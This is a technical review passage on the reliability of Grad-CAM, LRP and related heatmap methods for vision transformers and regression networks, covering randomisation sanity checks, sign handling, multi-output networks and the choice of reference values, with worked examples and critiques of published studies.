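| MAE | 0.38 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.46 |

With pretrained networks, Grad-CAM came last on both measures. With networks trained from scratch, it did slightly better than relevance with gradients and had the highest average IoU of the three. Chung and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is inadequate for vision transformers. However, they applied it to the last self-attention layer and cite Chefer and colleagues for this choice, so they seem to have tested the weak version that treats attention heads as channels. The result is little evidence of how well Grad-CAM works on patch tokens.

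The scores behind these averages also differ widely between tasks. In breast scans, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the box in at most 6 of 50 images, and no method had an IoU above 0.08. In images of the oesophagus, Grad-CAM scored between 0.52 and 0.88 on the pointing game. Chung and colleagues warn that the boxes for the oesophagus and bone images often include a lot of tissue outside the target, which inflates the scores, and recommend exact outlines instead.

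For bone X-rays, the network pretrained on labelled photographs and the one pretrained with MAE were almost equally accurate, at 81% and 82%, but Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.56 for the first and 0.30 for the second. Overlap scores like these can't show whether the second network relied more on evidence outside the boxes or Grad-CAM explained it less faithfully.

### The lung CT study

In *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) set out to measure this difference on 1,190 lung CT slices from 110 patients, labelled normal, benign or malignant. ViT-B/16 was the most accurate of the five networks at 89%, followed by DenseNet-161 (88%), ResNet-101 (87%), ResNet-50 (85%) and EfficientNet-B0 (83%).

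These numbers describe only the classifiers. Panboonyuen defines scores for the heatmaps' localisation, faithfulness and consistency between training runs, but reports no values for any of them. The evidence about Grad-CAM consists of ten example images, which Panboonyuen interprets inconsistently, writing in the abstract that Grad-CAM degrades significantly on the vision transformer but describing the transformer's maps in the results section as the most precise. The localisation score would also need changing before use, because it divides the overlap by the area of the tumour alone, so a heatmap that covered the entire image would get a perfect score.

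### Better localisation without better faithfulness

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. Explanation regularisation adds a training goal for a network's heatmap. Here, the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped image had to match the original image's map after the same flip or crop. This goal did not use tumour outlines.

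Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without this goal to distinguish three types of brain tumour. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients and kept each patient's slices together when splitting the data.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Mass accuracy | 11.2% | 18.0% |
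| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores rose, while the three removal tests showed no consistent improvement. The insertion and deletion areas both increased by 0.05, so the gap between them stayed at 0.37, as one would expect if the regularised network simply stayed more confident when part of the image was missing. Akter and colleagues used only one random seed, and the changes in the removal tests were no larger than the variation between different splits of the patients. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that faithfulness stayed the same, but it shows that better localisation doesn't guarantee better faithfulness.

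The dataset also shows why low overlap can be hard to interpret. Both networks identified over 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the tumour in less than 13% of cases. Earlier research had found that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, including the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. If the networks used that information, a faithful map should highlight it and would therefore fail the localisation test.

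### Scrambling the weights

A randomisation test needs no outlines. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, can produce pictures that look much like saliency maps. Looking at a map is therefore a poor way to judge whether it depends on the network. The paper proposed two versions of the test. The first replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output, and compares each new heatmap with the original. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

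A method whose maps hardly change in these tests can't show what the network learned. Grad-CAM and plain pixel gradients passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by Grad-CAM's.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly when maps were compared by structural similarity, which takes account of local brightness, contrast and pattern. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be partly because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, and two broad blobs can look alike even when they have different causes.

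### Objections to the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods. They prove that random noise scores close to the best possible result on structural similarity, because two unrelated noise maps have nothing in common. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse than pixel gradients on the randomisation test, but they were clearly better at predicting the effect of blurring parts of the image.

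Their second objection is that a network with scrambled upper layers still has much in common with the original. In Grad-CAM, scrambling only the layers above the chosen feature maps changes the channel weights but leaves the feature maps the same. A cell where no channel is active therefore correctly scores zero both before and after scrambling.

Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry information around a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores for this reason. A faithful heatmap should then stay similar too, but that similarity would count against it in the test. Vision transformers have skip connections throughout, so the objection probably applies to them as well.

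The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks, so the test gave no reason to prefer pixel gradients over it.

### Randomisation tests on transformers

Few randomisation tests of vision transformers exist, and some cover only a newly proposed method. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) scrambled the attention layers of DeiT-Small in stages and judged from the pictures that its new method's maps had broken down. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* measured the change for HiT, a transformer built to be easier to interpret. The correlation with the original maps fell below 0.5 once the classification layer was randomised, then levelled off.

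*Playing the network backward* (2026) compared several methods after randomising every convolutional and linear layer. Grad-CAM was among the most sensitive on convolutional networks. On ViT-B/16, the most sensitive were pixel gradients, smoothed pixel gradients and GAE, the generic attention method. LIME and KernelSHAP estimate importance by hiding regions of the image. Their heatmaps before and after randomisation had a correlation of about 0.86 on a measure that compares edges. Both methods first divide the image into regions by its appearance, so the region boundaries do not depend on the network. The paper cautions that sensitivity to the weights does not imply faithfulness.

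Cedro and Chlebus provide the clearest test of Grad-CAM itself on transformers. They randomised ten layers chosen at random and scored the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. Grad-CAM scored 0.69 on ViT-B/16, 0.57 on ViT-L/16, between 0.53 and 0.62 on five convolutional networks trained from scratch, and 0.90 on a pretrained ResNet-50. Ten layers make up a smaller share of a deeper network, so small differences between networks mean little. Grad-CAM had the lowest score of the five methods on all eight networks, but noisy maps have an advantage on this measure too.

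Cedro and Chlebus also shuffled the pixels of each image. The distance between the Grad-CAM maps before and after shuffling was 0.000 on both transformers and 0.026 to 0.101 on the convolutional networks. If the transformers' maps really didn't change, they can't show which parts of the image mattered. But this distance depends on the size of the scores, so the zero may only mean that the scores were tiny. Tiny scores would fit the suspected problem with the layer, because averaging the CLS token's gradient with 196 zeros makes the channel weights very small.

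If that is what happened, the maps changed under weight randomisation even though they came from patch tokens that could not affect the output. Those tokens and the CLS gradient both depend on the learned weights, so randomising the weights changes the map whether or not the map shows what each patch contributed.

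## Applying Grad-CAM to a predicted number

Grad-CAM's gradient step works unchanged on a regression network, since backpropagation can start from a predicted age $\hat y$ as well as from a class logit. Each gradient is then the number of years the prediction changes per unit increase in activation. The ReLU is harder to justify, because a regression network has no other classes to which the negative values could belong.

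### Two regions that cancel out

The two-channel classifier from the worked example becomes an age predictor if its output gets a bias of 40 years. The first channel is active at the top left and averages 0.5, and the second is active at the bottom right and averages 1. The prediction is

$$\hat y = 40 + 4\times 0.5 - 2\times 1 = 40.$$

The pattern at the top left adds 2 years, and the one at the bottom right subtracts 2. The bias is a constant and doesn't affect the gradients, so the signed map still has +2 at the top left and −2 at the bottom right. The ReLU then removes the −2. A viewer sees one bright spot and could easily conclude that the network ignored the bottom right.

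Which region disappears depends on an arbitrary choice of what the network predicts. If it instead predicted 100 minus the person's age, its output would be 60, which carries the same information. But every gradient would have the opposite sign, and the ReLU map would show only the bottom right.

The map can also be blank. If the first channel does not activate, the prediction is 38 and the signed map contains only the −2, which the ReLU sets to zero.

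### Four treatments of the sign

Published studies have dealt with negative values in at least four ways. The table applies each to the 40-year prediction, before any rescaling.

| Treatment | Top left | Bottom right | Question the map answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the ReLU | 2 | 0 | Which regions raised the estimate? |
| Take the absolute value of the weighted sum | 2 | 2 | Which regions shifted the estimate, in either direction? |
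| Keep the sign | 2 | −2 | Which regions raised the estimate, and which lowered it? |
| Use gradient magnitudes | 4 | 4 | Where are the patterns to which the estimate is sensitive? |

Zhang and colleagues kept the ReLU in their study of neck X-rays. They averaged the maps for each patient age from 4 to 40 and interpreted warm colours as a strong correlation with ageing. When the input contained only the vertebrae, the third and fourth vertebrae were weak on the maps before age 18 and strong afterwards. The network may have relied on these vertebrae more in adults, or it may have relied on them at every age, first to lower the estimate and later to raise it. An immature vertebra is a good reason to predict a low age, but the ReLU removes evidence that lowers the estimate.

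In *Using Deep Neural Networks for Predicting Age and Sex*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2021) used 66,643 chest X-rays of healthy adults. They replaced Grad-CAM's ReLU with the absolute value because negative features also affect a regression output. They then aligned the maps and averaged them within five-year age groups. Absolute values suit this averaging because the effects of a region that raises the estimate for some people and lowers it for others would otherwise cancel out.

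The drawback is that the maps no longer show whether a region raised or lowered the estimate. In people over 40, the maps highlighted the heart and the aortic arch, which Yang and colleagues connect to the way both change with age. Their explanation implies that these regions raised the estimates, but the maps would look the same if the regions had lowered them.

In some applications, the negative effects are the interesting ones. Font-Clos, Zanchi and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the failure of two-dimensional silica glasses*, trained networks on images of simulated sheets of glass. One predicted the failure strain, or how far a sheet stretches before it breaks. A weak spot should lower this number, so the standard ReLU would tend to hide the place where the sheet is about to fail. They also used absolute values.

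Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the sign in their maps of how authentic a picture looks. The signed map contains the most information, because anyone can compute the ReLU map or the absolute-value map from it, but not the reverse. It needs a different colour scale, because the usual rescaling to between 0 and 1 turns +2, 0 and −2 into 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives regions with no effect a mid-scale colour. Dividing by the largest absolute value instead keeps zero at zero.

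Stretching the scores to run from −1 to 1 can shift the zero point. If they range from −2 to 4, a score of 0 becomes −0.33, and a region with no effect turns faintly blue. Re Depaolini and Hasson describe this kind of scaling for a masking method that they compared with Grad-CAM.

Before computing their Grad-CAM maps, they also pruned the last convolutional layer, removing channels one at a time for as long as this reduced the error on the images they wanted to explain. They did this to remove noise from channels that contributed little, but the maps therefore describe the pruned network, not the original.

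### Gradient magnitudes

Govi, Sapienza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation*, studied EfficientPose, a convolutional network that estimates the position and rotation of an object in a photograph. Whether a rotation counts as positive or negative is a matter of convention, so they wanted only the size of each effect. They replaced the average gradient with the square root of the summed squares, and took absolute values before adding up the channels:

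$$\alpha_k=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)^2},\qquad L=\sum_k\big|\alpha_k A^k\big|$$

In the age example, the first channel has four gradients of 1, which give a weight of 2. The second has four gradients of −0.5, which give a weight of 1. Multiplying these weights by the activations of 2 and 4, respectively, gives 4 in both places. After rescaling, the map is the same as the absolute-value map.

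The two treatments differ when patterns with opposite effects share a cell. Suppose the second pattern moves to the top-left cell, where the first one is. The prediction is still 40, but +2 and −2 cancel within the cell, so the ReLU map, the absolute-value map and the signed map are all blank. The gradient-magnitude map gives the cell a score of 8.

The blank map correctly shows that the cell's net effect is zero, since erasing both patterns would leave the prediction at 40. But it doesn't show that erasing only one of them would shift the prediction by 2 years.

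Govi and colleagues squared the gradients so that those of opposite sign within a channel would not cancel when added. This prevents cancellation, but each channel still gets one weight for the whole grid. In the earlier two-cell example, the gradients were −1 and 3 and the activations 2 and 1, so the contributions were −2 and +3. The new weight is √10, about 3.2, and the map is (6.3, 3.2). The first cell is twice as bright as the second, although it had the smaller effect.

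### Dividing the age by 100

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LensAge index as a deep learning-based biological age*, estimated age from photographs of the eye's lens. They report that Grad-CAM failed to produce a heatmap directly because predicting an age is a regression problem. They obtained heatmaps after dividing the ages by 100, which put them in the same 0-to-1 range as a classifier's outputs.

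For a given network, this division cannot change the normalised map. Let the new output be $\hat y' = c\hat y + d$, where $c$ is positive. Dividing by 100 means $c = 0.01$ and $d = 0$. The constant $d$ disappears in the gradient, and $c$ multiplies every gradient equally, and with it every channel weight $\alpha_k$:

$$\frac{\partial \hat y'}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = c\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha'_k=c\,\alpha_k\quad\Rightarrow\quad L'=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(c\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big)=c\,L$$

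The last step holds because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which values the ReLU removes. The usual rescaling then cancels the constant:

$$\frac{cL-\min(cL)}{\max(cL)-\min(cL)}=\frac{L-\min L}{\max L-\min L}$$

In the age example, the prediction becomes 0.40 and the signed scores become 0.02 and −0.02. The ReLU removes the negative score, and rescaling turns the positive score into 1, as before.

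If Li and colleagues only rescaled the output of a trained network, something else must have fixed the problem. A map that is blank because all its values are negative stays blank after division. But if the software skipped rescaling the map and cut off every value above 1, dividing by 100 would reveal variation in a map that had been uniformly red.

They may instead have trained a new network on the divided ages, which could change the weights and therefore the map. Dividing the targets by 100 makes the squared errors 10,000 times smaller and moves the average target from about 55 to 0.55. Both changes could affect what the network learns, including how much of the prediction comes from the bias. These effects don't depend on the output resembling a probability, and Grad-CAM doesn't require that either, since on a classifier it normally starts from the logit, which can fall outside the range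 from 0 to 1.

The derivation also applies to curved output functions, but only within a single image. Yang and colleagues ended their network with an S-shaped sigmoid function that kept the predicted ages between 12 and 102. By the chain rule, the sigmoid multiplies all of an image's gradients by its own slope, so the normalised map is the same as without it. But the slope differs between images. At a prediction of 93 years it is 36% of its value at 57, so identical evidence would produce a much fainter raw map for the older person. Anyone who averages maps over many people therefore has to decide whether to normalise each one first.

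### Regression activation maps

For some networks, the signed map divides the predicted number exactly. Wang and Yang (2017), in *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection via Deep Convolutional Networks*, adapted class activation mapping to regression and called the result a regression activation map. Their networks graded diabetic damage to the retina on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe stage). Pooling reduced each of the last feature maps to one number, and a linear layer with a single output combined those numbers. With $w_k$ as the linear layer's weight for channel $k$, the map is

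$$G(i,j)=\sum_k w_kA^k_{ij},\qquad \hat y=\sum_{i,j}G(i,j).$$

Wang and Yang write the pooling as a sum and leave out the bias. Average pooling divides each value of $G$ by the number of cells, and the bias adds a constant, as in the exact split of a class score. In the age example, $G$ is 8 at the top left and −8 at the bottom right. Dividing by the four cells gives +2 and −2 years, and the bias adds the other 40. As before, these are Grad-CAM's values before the ReLU, so deleting the ReLU from existing Grad-CAM code produces a regression activation map for such a network.

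The map divides up only the difference between the prediction and the bias, which makes the bias an implicit reference value that nobody chose.

Re Depaolini and Hasson used heads with hidden layers, so their signed maps don't divide the rating exactly into points per region. When a network ends in a sigmoid, the split applies to the sigmoid's input rather than the predicted age. In the network by Yang and colleagues, adding 1 to that input would raise a prediction of 57 years by about 21 years, but a prediction of 93 by about 5.

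The exact split also holds for a vision transformer that averages its patch tokens before a linear output. As in classification, though, a token's content may not have come from its own patch.

The last feature maps in the original network had only 6 × 6 cells. To get more detail, Wang and Yang removed some of the later layers and fine-tuned the shortened networks on smaller images, which produced maps of 54 × 54 and 56 × 56 cells. They then averaged the maps from two such networks. For one eye, the two outputs were apparently 5.06 and 4.63, so the averaged map explains a combined prediction that neither network made. It also doesn't explain the full-size networks whose accuracy the paper reports.

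### Networks with many outputs

Some networks predict several numbers, such as the three components of a rotation in three dimensions, or a whole image. Grad-CAM needs a single number to differentiate, so the user has to choose one. Users can make this choice by accident, because TensorFlow, a common deep learning library, differentiates the sum of the outputs if it is passed several at once. Govi and colleagues' formula uses the gradient of the entire rotation vector and doesn't specify how they combined its components.

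In *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data*, Alishiri and Arzani (2026) deliberately applied Grad-CAM to the sum of a network's outputs. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image and then enlarges it, on simulated blood flow in a brain aneurysm. The U-Net used a 36 × 36 grid of flow speeds to predict a 36 × 36 grid of wall shear stress, the friction of the blood against the vessel wall. They then added up all 1,296 outputs and ran the standard Grad-CAM calculation, including the ReLU, on the total.

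The total is 1,296 times the average, so by the derivation above the normalised map also shows which regions raised the average predicted stress. However, a region can have a large effect on where the stress falls without affecting the average.

A small example shows the problem. Let $m_1=0.5$ and $m_2=1$ be the averages of the two channels from the age example, and let a network have two outputs:

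$$u_1=10+4m_1=12,\qquad u_2=10-4m_1+m_2=9$$

| Output explained | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 2 | 0 |
| $u_2$ | −2 | 1 |
| $u_1+u_2$ | 0 | 1 |

The top left has the largest effect on both outputs, but it vanishes from the map of their sum. Keeping the map's sign or taking its absolute value doesn't restore it, because the effects cancelled when the outputs were added, before Grad-CAM computed any weights. A flow feature that shifted stress from one part of the aneurysm wall to another would vanish in the same way.

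One remedy is to make a map for each output and add up the absolute values, which gives 4 for the top left and 1 for the bottom right. For the U-Net, this takes 1,296 backward passes per image. Choosing a narrower number that matches the question takes less computation. This could be the stress at one point or the average over the part of the wall that worries a doctor.

Adding outputs is even harder to justify when they have different units. If a network predicts an angle in radians and a distance in millimetres, switching the distance to metres shrinks its gradients a thousandfold but doesn't change the angle's gradients. Because this factor applies to only one of the outputs, it doesn't cancel, and the map changes.

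Font-Clos and colleagues avoided a sum by training two networks to predict where a sheet of glass would start to break, one for the horizontal coordinate and one for the vertical. They made a map for each and drew the two values at every point as an arrow. They report that the arrows point towards the fracture. But their formula takes absolute values, so neither component can be negative, and no arrow could point left or down. Arrows that converge on a point from all sides would need signed maps.

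The main proposal by Alishiri and Arzani does not reduce the output to a single number. Unlike the U-Net, their model is a sum of integrals over the input, so they can split the input into zones and compute the complete output field that each zone contributes. These fields add up exactly to the prediction. In the two-output example, the top left would contribute +2 to one output and −2 to the other, and these would not cancel out. However, the model predicts less accurately than a neural network designed for the same kind of task.

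## Choosing the value a regression explanation is measured against

The signed scores for the 40-year prediction are +2 and −2. They add up to zero because they explain the difference between the prediction and the network's bias, which is also 40. A doctor whose patient is 30 would instead ask why the network estimated 40 and not 30. In that question, 30 is the reference value, the output that the explanation compares the prediction with.

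Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) argue in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* that users have to supply the reference value when a network predicts a quantity. A classifier's score has a natural reference value of zero, the decision boundary where the answer changes from "cat" to "not a cat", so explaining the score relative to zero explains the decision. Zero has no such role on a scale of ages or prices. If a network values an item at $1,200 and the usual price is $1,000, the seller probably wants the reasons for the extra $200.

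The choice of baseline can change the whole explanation map. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a network to estimate the global mean temperature from a simulated map of one year's temperatures. The network predicted 15.4°C for 2022. They explained this prediction by comparing the 2022 map with four other inputs.

| Reference input | Network's output for it | Difference to explain | Where the largest scores fell |
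|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | Tropics and subtropics |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

Mamalakis and colleagues used two explanation methods, integrated gradients and an approximation of Shapley values. The two methods gave almost identical maps for the same reference input, so the differences in the table come from the reference, not the method.

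### Grad-CAM's map stays the same

Grad-CAM has no setting for a reference value. Explaining $\hat y-\tilde y$, the prediction minus the reference value, produces the same map as explaining $\hat y$, because the reference value is a constant and its gradient is zero. The age network gives +2 and −2 whether the user wants to know why it predicted 40 rather than 10 or rather than 60. HiResCAM has the same limitation.

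Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, tried a different route. They backpropagated the squared difference between the prediction and the reference value, then used the result in Grad-CAM. By the chain rule, this gives

$$\frac{\partial(\hat y-\tilde y)^2}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=2(\hat y-\tilde y)\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

The reference value now appears, but only in a factor that multiplies every gradient equally. Changing the reference value can strengthen the map, weaken it or flip its sign, but doesn't alter its pattern.

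Prabhushankar and colleagues' network rated the quality of a compressed photograph of a lighthouse at 0.58. The map for "why 0.58, rather than 0.75?" highlighted the lighthouse, and the map for "why 0.58, rather than 1?" also included the cliff and parts of the sky. The factors are −0.34 and −0.84, so the second map should have the same pattern as the first but be about 2.5 times stronger. The maps were displayed without normalisation, which could make faint regions visible in the stronger one. The network also rates the image patch by patch, so if each patch's own rating enters the formula, the factor varies between patches and the pattern itself could change.

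In a classifier, Grad-CAM can use separate gradients for each class because each class has its own logit. A regression network has only one output, so the questions about 0.75 and 1 both concern that output.

### A reference value and a reference input

Mamalakis and colleagues point out that in a linear network, input $x_i$ contributes $w_i(x_i-\tilde x_i)$ relative to a reference input $\tilde x_i$. The same formula applies to feature maps when only average pooling and a linear layer follow them, so a user of such a network can change the explanation map by choosing reference feature maps.

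In the age example, suppose another person has the top-left pattern but not the bottom-right one, so the network predicts 42. Measured against this person, the top left scores 0 and the bottom right scores −2, which correctly adds up to 40 − 42. But a third person might have both patterns, with the top-left one twice as strong. The network would again predict 42, but the top left would score −2 and the bottom right 0.

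The answer to "why 40 and not 42?" therefore depends on which 42-year-old the user chooses for comparison. Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging the explanations over several reference inputs, which makes the result depend less on any one of them but takes more computation. Comparing images cell by cell makes sense only if they are aligned, as brain scans and cropped faces often are.

### Scores in years or euros

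A logit has no unit, so people mostly use a classifier's heatmap as a picture. A regression heatmap can be in years or euros, so it can be used to calculate, for example, how much of a price to attribute to one part of a product. This works only if the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference value. Letzgus and colleagues consider this property, called conservation, crucial in regression, and prefer Shapley values, integrated gradients and LRP to methods that only measure sensitivity.

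Conservation alone isn't sufficient. Multiplying a heatmap by a constant can give it the right total, but Letzgus and colleagues note that the individual scores are then unlikely to be the true contributions. The usual rescaling of a Grad-CAM map to between 0 and 1 removes the unit. Letzgus and colleagues also advise against sorting the target into classes or transforming it nonlinearly when the unit matters. Standardising the target during training does no harm if the finished network converts its output back to the original unit.

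*The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* applies LRP to networks that estimate age from brain scans. The relevance of all voxels adds up to the predicted age, so for the same prediction, voxels in a larger brain get less relevance on average. The researchers therefore had to correct for brain size before comparing people. Because they sum to the full age, the scores in effect explain why the network predicted, say, 70 rather than 0.

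### An auction with two bidders

Letzgus and colleagues illustrate the problem with an auction in which the highest bidder pays what they bid. Two people bid 1,100 and 900, so the price is 1,100. Relative to zero, they share the credit about equally, since either bid alone would have produced a substantial price. If the higher bidder arrives first, they add 1,100 to the price and the lower bidder adds nothing. In the opposite order, the lower bidder adds 900 and the higher bidder adds 200. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 650 for the higher bidder and 450 for the lower.

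If the seller would not have sold for less than 1,000, the amount to explain is the extra 100, and only the first bidder contributed to it. The Shapley values become 100 and 0.

Gradients can't be used to make this distinction because they are the same for every reference value. A small increase in the higher bid raises the price by the same amount, and a small increase in the lower bid has no effect, so the gradients are 1 and 0. Multiplying them by the bids gives the first bidder all the credit. That is correct for a reference value of 1,000 but not for 500, where the second bidder deserves 200 of the 600.

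Turning a regression problem into a classification problem, such as "why is the price above 1,000?", loses the amount by which the price exceeds 1,000. A classifier's score could be the price itself or the price squared and divided by 1,000, because both pass 1,000 at the same price. At a price of 1,100, the excess to explain would be 100 with the first score and 210 with the second.

### Why a new bias does not help LRP

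LRP starts from the output, so it might seem enough to subtract the reference value from the last layer's bias. The network then outputs $y-\tilde y$ directly. But the result depends on how LRP treats biases. If the bias gets its own share of the relevance, it absorbs the entire change, and every neuron keeps the score $a_jw_j$ that it had before. If LRP leaves the bias out, each neuron gets

$$R_j=\frac{a_jw_j}{\sum_k a_kw_k}\,(y-\tilde y),$$

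so all the scores shrink by the same factor. The pattern is the same in both cases.

Letzgus and colleagues write the auction as a small network with three hidden neurons:

$$y=\tfrac12\max(x_1+x_2,0)+\tfrac12\max(x_1-x_2,0)+\tfrac12\max(x_2-x_1,0)$$

For bids of 1,100 and 900, the activations are 2,000, 200 and 0. The coarse neuron, which adds the bids and represents the general price level, contributes 1,000 to the price. The neuron that subtracts the lower bid from the higher contributes 100, so the coarse neuron dominates the explanation. LRP's z⁺-rule, which ignores negative weights, gives the bidders 650 and 450. Changing the bias and leaving it out of the rule turns these into 59 and 41. The total is now correct, but the second bidder still gets 41% of the profit despite contributing nothing to it.

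### Retraining and restructuring

Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways to change the network's internal calculation as well as its output. One is to retrain the network to predict $y-\tilde y$, using only examples whose outputs fall within a chosen range around the reference value. Training could shift the output by changing only the last bias, so they recommend freezing that bias.

The other is to restructure the last two layers without any training. This requires a set of reference activations, which would make the last layer output the reference value. Many sets would do. Letzgus and colleagues lower all the activations by the same amount $t$, stopping at zero, until the output is right:

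$$\tilde a_j=\max(a_j-t,\,0),\qquad \sum_j w_j\tilde a_j=\tilde y$$

LRP then explains only the remainder, $a_j-\tilde a_j$. This step is called "flooding" because subtracting the reference removes most of the large activations and leaves the small ones.

In the auction, lowering the activations by 100 gives reference activations of (1900, 100, 0), and half their sum is 1,000, as required. The remainders are 100, 100 and 0, which contribute 50, 50 and 0 to the profit. The coarse neuron's share falls from 1,000 of 1,100 to 50 of 100.

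LRP has no standard rule for a ReLU neuron with a constant subtracted from its output. With $\rho$ as the ReLU and $z_j$ as the neuron's input, Letzgus and colleagues replace each such neuron with three ordinary ones:

$$\rho(z_j)-\tilde a_j=\rho(z_j-\tilde a_j)+\rho(-z_j)-\rho(\tilde a_j-z_j)$$

This triples the size of the last hidden layer but leaves the function unchanged. Applying the z⁺-rule to the restructured auction network, again without biases, gives the result in the last row:

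| Explanation | First bidder | Second bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference value 0 | 650 | 450 |
| Shapley values, reference value 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| LRP with a new bias | 59 | 41 |
| LRP after restructuring | 77.5 | 22.5 |

Restructuring removes almost half of the second bidder's undeserved credit. The rest remains because the coarse neuron still has half the relevance and divides it between both bids.

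### Tests on five small datasets

Letzgus and colleagues measured the improvement on five datasets with 4 to 13 input features, few enough to compute Shapley values for comparison. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on each dataset. The table shows the error relative to the Shapley values when the reference value is halfway between the output for an all-zero input and the highest output. Random scores with the correct total would have an error of 1.

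| Dataset | Scaled LRP scores | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of eight bids | 0.260 | 0.204 | 0.210 |
| Linear function | 0.341 | 0.245 | 0.267 |
| Nonlinear function (Friedman) | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.124 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.344 | 0.284 | 0.278 |
| Boston house prices | 0.382 | 0.332 | 0.266 |

Scaling multiplies ordinary LRP scores by $(y-\tilde y)/y$. Changing the bias and leaving it out of the LRP rule has the same effect. Over all datasets and reference values, the error was about 22% lower with restructuring than with scaling, and about 17% lower with retraining. Subtracting an equal share of the reference value from every score did far worse, with an error of 4.94 on the auction data.

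Both remedies help, but much of the error remains. Restructuring worked better in networks with only 20 hidden neurons. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that a larger network can spread one coarse effect over many neurons with small activations, which flooding wrongly treats as fine detail. This is a concern for image networks, which are much larger than the ones in this test.

### Three faces and three ages

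For a demonstration on images, Letzgus and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with a new regression head on about 20,000 photographs of faces. They restructured the head for reference values of 10, 40 and 80 years and made LRP maps for three people.

When the prediction for a 96-year-old was measured against a reference age of 10, the whole face had positive scores. With a reference age of 80, the positive scores were mainly around the eyes. The image of a 50-year-old, measured against 40, had no strong positive or negative scores, which Letzgus and colleagues interpret as a face without unusual features for its age. For a one-year-old, the eye region explained why the network predicted less than 10. With higher reference ages, the area around the baby's hat became more important, apparently as evidence for a higher age. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the network may have responded to the hat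 as if it were white hair.

These maps show what a reference value can add, but there are only three, and nobody tested whether removing the hat would change the prediction. For reference values above the prediction, Letzgus and colleagues also modified the flooding formula by hand, lowering activations with negative weights and raising those with positive weights by a quarter as much. In the convolutional layers, they used a rule that passes on only positive contributions. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, advise against such rules when a predicted quantity can go up or down, because these rules discard opposing evidence.

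### What the remedies cost

Restructuring works only if the network ends in a ReLU layer followed by a linear layer, which may include average pooling. Many convolutional networks meet this condition, but a vision transformer whose last hidden layer uses a different activation function doesn't. A network with several outputs needs a separate restructuring for each output.

Retraining works with any architecture, but it needs suitable training data and must be repeated for each reference value. It can also change what the network relies on, for example by adding or removing a shortcut, and the heatmap would then no longer describe the original network.

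An experiment by Letzgus and colleagues suggests this risk is real. They trained SchNet, a network that predicts the energy holding a molecule together, and retrained it with a reference value based on the average energy per atom. The two versions were about equally accurate, with average errors of 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts. The retrained version's maps distinguished strong from weak bonds much more clearly. But when the researchers stretched one bond in a molecule, the original predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained version predicted 2.46. Subtracting a constant can't affect this change, so the two networks had learned different functions.

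*XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) developed retraining further by splitting the output into ranges, each with its own "range expert". With ranges of 38.5 years, a predicted age of 85 becomes 38.5 + 38.5 + 8, and explaining the last term shows why the prediction is above 77.

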